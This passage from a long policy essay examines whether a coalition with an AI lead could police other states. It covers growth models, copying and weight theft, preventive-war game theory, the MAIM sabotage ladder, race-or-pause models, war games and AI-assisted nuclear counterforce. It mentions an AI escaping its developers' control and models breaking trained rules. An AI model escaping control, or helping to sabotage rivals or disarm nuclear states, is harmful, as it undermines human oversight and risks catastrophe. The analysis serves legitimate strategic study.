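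An acceleration might also do little for the abilities a coalition needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics, but slowly at messier work. A lead in checkable tasks would probably help more with breaking into computers than with interpreting a rival's intentions or running an occupation.

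### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI might also become a lead in wealth. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how large that lead could become, setting aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

If AI let a country with 25% of world output, about the American share, double its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, the country would produce about 56% of world output after two years and about 90% after five. If world output started at 100, the country's output would rise from 25 to 100 in the first two years, while everyone else's would rise from 75 to about 79.6.

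Yearly doubling is a bold assumption. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson noted that even 30% annual growth would be unprecedented, and judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Assumption | Country's share after two years | When it passes half of world output |
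|---|---|---|
| It doubles yearly, the rest grow 3% | 56% | After about 1.7 years |
| It grows 30% a year, the rest 3% | 35% | After about 4.7 years |
| It doubles yearly, the rest grow 50% | 37% | After about 3.8 years |
| It doubles yearly, and the rest do too from one year later | 39% | Never |
| It doubles yearly, and the rest do too from six months later | 32% | Never |

In the bottom two rows the country has a lead of one year or six months, and its share stops rising when the lead ends. Its final share depends on how many times its output doubles during the lead. With a six-month lead, the country would pass half of world output only if its output doubled about every 3.7 months or faster. If it doubled every month, the country would end up with about 95%.

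Davidson's argument relies on size rather than a head start. He thinks that once AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster. His formula is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. In this formula, by the time the leader's output becomes infinite, a country that started at half the leader's size has only doubled its output.

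If a country with 25% of world output cut itself off, the others could trade among themselves as a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States and its allies already have that, and Davidson thinks the United States might reach about 70% alone if AI raised its share the way the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. But members of a coalition that outgrew the world may foresee being left behind in turn. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together.

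No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and with fast enough growth it would recover in weeks or months. This assumes the break hurts everyone equally, but a bloc without the main chip factories might be hurt more.

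Even an enormous economic lead would not give control over every outsider. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States dominates neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Wealth would be more useful against states that depend on the coalition's trade.

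### Would followers catch up by copying?

The only objection to his argument that Davidson finds fairly convincing is that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks copying will be too slow for rivals to catch up. He argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff, a transition to superintelligence that takes years, could give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Defending this on LessWrong, he wrote that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's progress were 100 times as fast as normal, a rival's engineers would still need months or years to take a product apart, work out how to make it and build a factory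 for it, and by then the product would be obsolete. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. He thinks a military lead of 20 years, or perhaps 40, has arguably been enough for a small country to beat a large one.

The takeoff in this argument can last for years, but at some point progress must become extremely fast. For a six-month lead to match the 20 to 30 years of advantage that Aschenbrenner attributes to the coalition against Iraq, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times as fast as before.

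Davidson replied that the follower would have AI as well. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, so he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention 100-fold and copying by less. Kokotajlo answered that the follower's AI would be much worse. In AI 2027, a scenario he co-wrote, when the leader has a 100-fold speed-up, a project six months behind has AI that is not yet as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that this would be a big advantage, perhaps equivalent to 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

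The remaining disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo is mostly about how soon an industrial explosion would follow the software explosion. Davidson expects the software explosion to run out, after which the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots, power plants and factories then took many more years, the follower would still have time to compete. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already own more than half of the useful economy when the follower's AI caught up.

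Davidson calculated how fast a single company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories, and the rest of the world had $400 trillion. It would need nine doublings, to $512 trillion, to get ahead. If its rivals would catch up in nine months, its robots and factories would have to double every month. He estimated that the doubling time soon after human-level AI would be about a year. He later accepted that the count should start after the software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better, but he still thought the company would probably not get ahead.

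Some physical inputs belong to outsiders or to independent companies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. Davidson thinks that a leader who tried to replace it would lose many months, and that a rival could work with ASML in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could buy the company, hack it or outbid it for its suppliers. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity among the constraints on future growth in compute. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economics that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. This suggests that a coalition with the best software but ordinary factories might not grow faster than its rivals.

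The coalition's own companies may spread much of the growth from AI to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by selling AI that tells German workers how to build better robots in German factories. The German government could tax those factories, and German engineers could study them. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid the sales and accept lower growth at home. Davidson expects that only a large, well-coordinated government effort could stop the sales, possibly by a bloc that extended today's chip export controls.

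The growth equation also shows how much a follower would gain by stealing the leader's model weights. In the first table above, a follower that stole them at month 22.5 would go from a fifth of the leader's efficiency to all of it. After that, their chip supplies would matter, because research speed in Ord's model is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. A leader with ten times the chips would improve its software ten times as fast if λ were 1, and about three times as fast if λ were 0.5. A follower with few chips would therefore fall behind again unless it kept stealing. If software efficiency doubled every month, two-month-old weights would be a quarter as efficient as the leader's current ones.

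Kokotajlo thinks theft will become harder once AI does the research, because no human employee will know the secrets and better AI will defend the leader's computers. Davidson agrees, but he thinks spies and hackers account for only a small part of copying. For example, OpenAI made it much easier for others to build systems like its reasoning model o1 merely by announcing the model with a chart of its performance. Thieves could also steal the weights just before the intelligence explosion, while people still guard them, and then start their own explosion at almost the same time as the leader.

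Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was about sabotage. If the leader could stop everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, companies like ASML could no longer wait for a second buyer, and the leader's advantage would be massive. The lead that makes policing possible would then itself depend on policing, and the coalition would have to disable its rivals' projects early, when it was only months ahead and had gained little from the intelligence explosion.

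### How well the deciding quantities are known

If growth is steady, researchers can roughly estimate the ratio of λ to β by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, though other estimates reach 60-fold. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole trebles each year, the three- to tenfold estimates give a ratio between 1 and about 2, which seems to satisfy Ord's condition.

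But this leaves out the chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Better software can supply more AI researchers without supplying more chips. If researchers and experiments can't replace each other, a million AI scientists might spend most of their time waiting for results. One attempt to measure how well one can replace the other was inconclusive, and companies publish no figures on how much compute they use to run AI researchers.

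The METR note describes the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its model. Companies could easily report generation times, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to. The doubling time of a robot economy is mostly guesswork, since no such economy exists. Davidson says he is least sure how quickly copying would happen after human-level AI, how much effort it would take to prevent, and whether any country would make that effort.

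Better data might not remove the uncertainty in time. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth can later speed up or stall. He adds that tiny differences decide the outcome near the threshold, but measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy. A coalition that relied on its lead widening would probably have to commit to policing before it knew whether the lead would widen.

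## Game theory and war games: how outsiders would respond

Outsiders would have to choose whether to accept the coalition's rule, try to catch up, or attack its projects while they still could, before they knew how far it would pull ahead. Game theorists study such decisions by listing what each side can do and how much it values each result, then looking for combinations of choices in which neither side would do better by changing only its own. In war games, people play governments and the organisers record what they do. Game theorists can work out which beliefs would lead a state to attack, but not which beliefs Beijing or Moscow will hold. War game players risk nothing real, so they may not choose as governments would.

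### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a way to divide it that both would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. In his basic model, two states bargain over a territory, and if they fight, the winner takes all of it. Suppose the territory is worth 100, fighting would destroy a fifth of that, and each state has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 to each state (0.5 × 80), so both would rather split the territory equally and get 50 each.

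Suppose that one state is rising and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. War will then be worth 72 to it, so it will accept no less than 72, which leaves its rival at most 28. The rival can get 40 by fighting now. Both would be better off than in a war now if the rising state took only 55 next year, but it cannot commit to that, because once it is strong it will want more. This commitment problem can cause a preventive war even when each side knows everything about the other.

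A small shift in power does not have this effect. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 40%, it could still expect up to 52 next year, which is better than fighting now. In this simplified version, war becomes attractive when the chance falls by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear power in decline would therefore not start an all-out war to stop a rival from pulling ahead, unless it feared something worse than defeat, such as an AI that nobody controlled, though it might still try something much smaller.

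Aschenbrenner's plan faces the commitment problem because Washington would promise China noninterference only when China was least able to enforce the promise.

Powell also describes how a state may go to war because fighting once to remove a threat would take fewer resources than deterring it forever. Since policing could last for decades, a coalition might at some point prefer replacing a hostile government to monitoring its data centres every year. Outsiders can anticipate this too, which gives them a reason to resist even a narrow rule.

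### What outsiders would have to reveal

Large, rapid shifts in power rarely come from economic growth alone. Most come from military investment, according to an article by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs that Monteiro describes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*. Because a state chooses whether to invest, the threat of attack can deter it. If rivals could see the choice perfectly, a state would expect a dangerous investment to provoke an attack and would not make it, so there would be no war. In such cases, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the state has invested.

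AI fits this argument only partly. Training a superintelligence is a deliberate investment, but companies also build large data centres to sell chatbots and programming tools, so a rival may see a data centre without knowing its purpose. The argument also assumes that the expected attack would work, but a state that thought it could survive sabotage might invest openly.

Monitoring could remove the uncertainty, but too much of it can threaten the security of the state under inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, without creating this threat. They trace failures of arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War to this trade-off.

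The same trade-off could be severe for AI. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn where the chips are, how the cooling works and which algorithms the developers use. The coalition could use this knowledge to sabotage the site or copy the methods, so even a compliant outsider might refuse inspection. A small coalition has an extra difficulty because it wants to inspect outsiders' sites while keeping its own closed.

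*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying, though it calls the idea speculative. The outsider would still have to trust software that its rival may have helped to write.

### When an attack pays

A simple rule combines these considerations. A preventive attack pays when

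q × s × L > C

Here q is the chance that the project is the forbidden one the attacker fears, and s is the chance that an attack would stop it for long enough to matter. L is the loss the attacker would avert, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking, including through retaliation.

Let L be 100, C be 20 and s be 0.6. If q is 0.5, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30, which exceeds 20, so the attack is worthwhile. If q is 0.3, the benefit is 18 and the attack isn't worthwhile. The break-even value of q is one in three, so a state that followed the rule exactly would sometimes attack on evidence that was wrong two times out of three.

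The rule applies whether the coalition attacks an outsider or an outsider attacks the coalition. The invented numbers in the next table show how much the answer depends on the target.

| Case | q | s | Benefit (L = 100) | C | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition bombs a suspected site in a weak state | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Coalition bombs a suspected site in a nuclear-armed state | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | 60 | No |
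| Nuclear-armed outsider bombs the leader's main data centres | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54 | 60 | No |
| The same outsider secretly sabotages the leader's training runs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | 10 | Yes |

Because weak states can do little to retaliate, the coalition could gain from attacking one even if it saw only a one-in-ten chance that the state's project was dangerous. Nine out of ten such attacks would hit a harmless project. This calculation leaves out anger among other governments, which would raise C and which a coalition that valued its legitimacy would take into account.

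Outsiders can easily identify the leader because its companies announce that they are trying to build superintelligence. The remaining doubt is whether they will succeed. Bombing is probably still too dangerous. If there were a 2% chance of a nuclear exchange, and the attacker valued that loss at 1,000, the risk alone would add 20 to C. Secret sabotage works less often but has a much lower C, so it may be the more likely response.

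Waiting for better evidence can make matters worse. Suppose an outsider is 35% sure today that a project is dangerous and has a 60% chance of stopping it, for an expected benefit of 21. In a year it will be 90% sure, but the leader will have protected the project better, so the chance of stopping it will be only 20% and the expected benefit 18. If C is 20, attacking is worthwhile only now, while the evidence is weak.

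These numbers are judgements, and each side would make its own. The rule also treats the attack as a single decision, although a target that expects an attack may hide or protect its project, or attack first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the superpowers' AI projects are already exposed to one another in much the way the rule suggests. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if a rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival can dominate other states, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. They conclude that other states will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a state that expects this will not start.

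Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, secretly degrading a training run or making GPUs fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks that delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those data centres or power plants.
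5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may not notice sabotage. They also doubt that building underground would protect a leader. They estimate that it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

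Several proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep sabotage from becoming war. States would tell each other which actions they regard as more serious, place data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They would also let rivals inspect enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. The standoff would allow time for verification, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to last for decades.

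If MAIM describes the world correctly, a small coalition could not police a peer by pulling far ahead, because the peer would stop it from gaining that lead. But the peers could still police everyone else. Under the same strategy, states would track chips and protect model weights to keep them from terrorists. Protecting weights conflicts somewhat with leaving laboratories open to sabotage by rivals, since a laboratory that Chinese hackers can get into is probably open to other skilled hackers too.

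### Would states carry out the threat?

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take actions that delay American AI by at least six months. If China takes such actions, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

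Those figures are one critic's judgement, but they show how much MAIM requires. China would have to take a technology seriously before anyone had built it, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. China would also have to attack a nuclear-armed country. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they add that leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

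The threat may also come too late. Nuclear deterrence concerns a distinct event, the launch of a weapon, but AI development proceeds in many small steps. A leader could add computing power gradually without giving rivals an obvious moment to act. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that full automation of AI research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take months to years in most projections. They name fully autonomous AI research as one clear red line and argue that vaguer ones can also work. For example, nobody has published the exact scale of cyberattack on American infrastructure that would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it.

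One objection is that the threatened punishment may be too small to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100, the project costs 20, and rivals would stop it 60% of the time. The bid is still worth 20 on average (0.4 × 100 − 20). To remove the temptation, rivals would have to stop it at least 80% of the time or impose a further penalty.

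Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Threats can steer it away from the riskiest methods, and protecting the project takes money away from research. If the state fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn what it intends. This is a good argument that sabotage would slow a race, but a weaker one that the threat of sabotage would prevent it.

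They also answer critics who compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation, so the victim must know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project it fears, which sets the project back whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Anonymity may make sabotage easier, but a victim that cannot identify the attacker might blame the wrong state.

Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that any race to superintelligence would carry it, with or without their recommendations. They argue that the recommendations would make it more manageable. But the recommendations need rivals to cooperate, and Delaney points out that people who prefer an American race would do the opposite, hardening data centres and promising severe retaliation. A coalition that intended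 to police the world would probably have to take both of those steps, and its rivals could reasonably see them as preparation for dominance.

### Racing or pausing

The case for using an AI lead to police the world usually assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing dangerous, because a rival that understands the stakes would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. The rival might stay passive if it did not know how important the project was, if the project were secret, or if it expected to win the race itself. But the paper assumes that governments know how important the project is, and the project is probably too large to keep secret. If the rival has a good chance of winning, the leader can't count on a decisive lead.

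This argument is strong against a plan that depends on a lead large enough to end nuclear deterrence, but weaker against a plan for a modest lead, because that gives nuclear rivals less reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also dispute the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but fears being the only one to hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. The state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so better verification could change its decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would not change the decision, because a state does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will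 hold back.

The game that states are in depends on how bad they think an uncontrolled AI would be. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states would race even if they thought the technology unsafe, since everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But the state that creates the risk also bears it, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when that risk would outweigh the prize.

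In their model, a leader and a follower each either race or pause. Pausing is completely safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. Racing raises a state's chance of winning against a rival that has paused. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, is measured in the same unit. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and both sides are fairly certain what superintelligence requires.

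| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed for the leader to pause while the follower races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 0 |

In the model, the further ahead the leader is, the more willing it is to pause and the less willing the follower is. A leader with a 95% chance of winning gains almost nothing by rushing. The follower has a 5% chance of winning if both pause and an 18% chance if it races while the leader pauses, so it will race unless it thinks catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good. A coalition with a large lead that paused and asked others to do the same would therefore need a way to stop them from racing. The model doesn't include sabotage, so it cannot show whether sabotage would work.

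When rivals are equally strong, the cost needed for a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. It falls by about the same amount if uncertainty about reaching superintelligence doubles. A coalition could bring about the first change by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, warnings from researchers, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This is weak evidence that a mutual pause is near, because leaders may also see winning as more valuable than before. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

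The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its model has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would make a pause harder to sustain. The two-player limit is serious here because a coalition would have many outsiders to police.

### Could the leader reassure outsiders?

Outsiders would have less reason to attack if they believed the leader would leave them alone. In the rule above, reassurance lowers L, the loss they hope to prevent. With q at 0.5, s at 0.6 and C at 20, an attack is no longer worthwhile once L falls below about 67, so partial reassurance might be enough.

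Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call trampling. They identify two problems. Breaking a promise may do the United States serious harm today but little harm after AI has made it far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, through an election or because power changes what leaders want.

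Most of the usual ways to make a promise believable work badly here. A president's public promise might carry little weight, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might care little about its reputation. Spending money on a visible gesture of goodwill would not show that the United States was restrained, because an aggressive government would spend it just as readily. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable.

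An escrow arrangement is more promising. The United States would hand over assets that it would get back only if it kept its promise. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which might be enormous, and that governments have little experience with anything like this.

The strongest assurance a leading coalition could give would be to remove its own ability to trample other countries. Developers could try to build AI systems that refuse to help with wonder weapons or devastating cyberattacks, or include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the rules they train their models to follow. But today's models sometimes break such rules, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training cheaply. Rivals would also need to know that there was no secret second model, and the refusal would have to carry over to each new generation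 of AI that the previous one helped build.

A coalition that intends to police outsiders also needs the cyber and military abilities that such a guarantee would remove. An AI that always respected sovereignty would not help to disable a foreign data centre. The coalition could promise to attack only forbidden AI projects, but outsiders would have to trust its judgement about which projects were forbidden, and an AI able to carry out those attacks could probably do more.

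Patell and Guest are more optimistic when outsiders are unsure. Other governments may doubt that AI can be decisive, that the United States will build such AI, or that it would want to dominate them, and they may expect to catch up eventually. Modest reassurance could then be enough to dissuade them from attacking. But the same doubts make the coalition's threats less frightening.

### What war games can add

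Players in war games can respond in ways a formal model does not allow. The largest published set of war games on AI competition comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which teams represent governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and that cybersecurity was very important. It also reports that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong incentives to compete. This finding counts somewhat against relying on a lead alone, though the evidence is facilitators' recollections, not a controlled comparison.

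RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises cast players as senior American national security officials after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, they face deadly cyberattacks on the United States and have to decide how to respond before they know whether a foreign state, a smaller group or an AI is responsible, even though the right response depends heavily on the answer. The scenario is useful evidence about attribution, which a coalition would need before it punished anyone, but it tests how officials handle an attack on their own country more than how they would use a lead to police others.

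The AI Futures Project has run tabletop exercises in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. About 25 of these exercises informed its scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals the leading American model. The US president then orders cyberattacks to disable China's main AI developer, but they do little damage because China has isolated its computers. The writers chose that outcome, so it isn't evidence that a real attack would fail. In one ending, the United States keeps racing and loses control of its AI. In the other, it slows down, keeps its lead and eventually makes a deal with China.

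The same caution applies to war games. Organisers decide in advance how fast AI improves, how often sabotage works and whether a lead becomes military power, which are the main points in dispute. Players know that nobody will die, and volunteers may already worry about AI. The samples are also small, so if outsiders attacked the leader in five of ten identical games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Organisers could learn more by replaying one scenario many times with officials from several countries and changing only the size of the lead.

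## Nuclear analysis: whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed outsider

The size of the lead matters most when the outsider has nuclear weapons. Under the rule for preventive attacks, bombing such a state is almost never worthwhile, because the attacker could lose cities in retaliation. If AI took away the outsider's ability to retaliate, the coalition could treat it much like a weak state. Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power by force, and governments keep the details of their arsenals secret. The evidence on whether AI could do it therefore consists of expert reasoning from physics, Cold War history and public information.

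### What nuclear weapons protect

The political scientist James Fearon makes the main case that AI could not disarm a nuclear-armed outsider, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so size and wealth matter much less. The United States has not been able to make even North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons, and a coalition would be making much the same kind of demand about AI.

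Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore prevail in a crisis if it cares more about the outcome.

However, nuclear threats are believable only when a state's vital interests are at stake. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They conclude that a United States that lost the AI race would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. By the same reasoning, a coalition with a large lead could probably act against a data centre that China had built in a third country. Attacking one inside China would be riskier. Beijing probably wouldn't start a nuclear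 war over one building, but it might if it saw the attack as the first step towards disarming China.

### How complete a strike would have to be

A disarming attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", has to destroy every weapon at almost the same moment. Suppose the outsider has 200 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

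| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 200 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Firing more warheads at each launcher helps only if the attacker knows where the launcher is. If the attacker has a 99% chance of locating each launcher, its chance of destroying all of them is at most 13%, however many warheads it fires.

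In a real attack the failures would not be independent, because one wrong assumption about the outsider's decoys could make many shots fail at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mistake that leaves 20 launchers intact, and the strike otherwise succeeds completely. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance of complete success rises from 13% to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, 20 launchers survive instead of two or three. The 13% is therefore not a forecast, and an attacker would also need to estimate the chance of a shared mistake with very little evidence.

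### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment explained why in an interview recorded in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping is making the background noisier. A patrolling submarine can be anywhere in tens of millions of square miles, and some are so quiet that they have collided with each other.

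AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals that humans would miss, from sonar, satellites, and detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a large constellation of radar satellites to detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites would measure depth with laser pulses and could detect submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

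He acknowledges that wakes show only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. A submarine captain could therefore slow down, dive deeper or wait for cloud. Winter-Levy adds that most underwater drones cannot stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances, and that Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay near home, where their own forces can protect them. Defenders can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. A writer for West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that swarms of drones could imitate a submarine's movements and sounds, with AI adjusting the disguise. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and China in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of any foreign navy.

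An attacker would have to destroy every missile submarine, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy recommends, expects these submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years.

Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles between hiding places, are more vulnerable. Russia and China both have them. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI could learn to recognise them from plenty of pictures. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude.

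Launcher crews can respond by moving at night or under cloud, hiding in tunnels, covering roads with netting and driving faster. In a crisis, their government could shoot down the attacker's satellites. It could also use cheap decoys. If 800 fake trucks drove around with the 200 real ones and the attacker couldn't tell them apart, it would need 2,000 warheads to fire two at each. The New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy only 1,550. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, so an outsider that is far behind in AI could still use them.

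### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A coalition could tolerate a few surviving missiles if it could shoot them down. AI could predict their paths faster, distinguish warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at around 20 times the speed of sound, and hundreds might arrive together. According to Winter-Levy, the US government is considering a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

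Even a modest defence would be useful after a first strike. In the 99% row of the table, about two launchers survive. If each fired one missile and the defence stopped 90% of them, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 13% to 82%. This is the best argument for taking the three routes together. The argument fails if one submarine escapes, because the same defence would let through about 20 of its 200 warheads.

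Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and an outsider can disguise its missile tests so that foreign algorithms train on misleading data. It can also deliver warheads without ordinary missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly cross thousands of miles of ocean by itself. Fearon asks why a state that feared a perfect missile shield would not smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

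The most extreme response, which Goldstein and Salib call extraordinarily dangerous, would be for the outsider to threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory. A large enough detonation might cause a nuclear winter that would also affect the coalition, and no missile defence could prevent it.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

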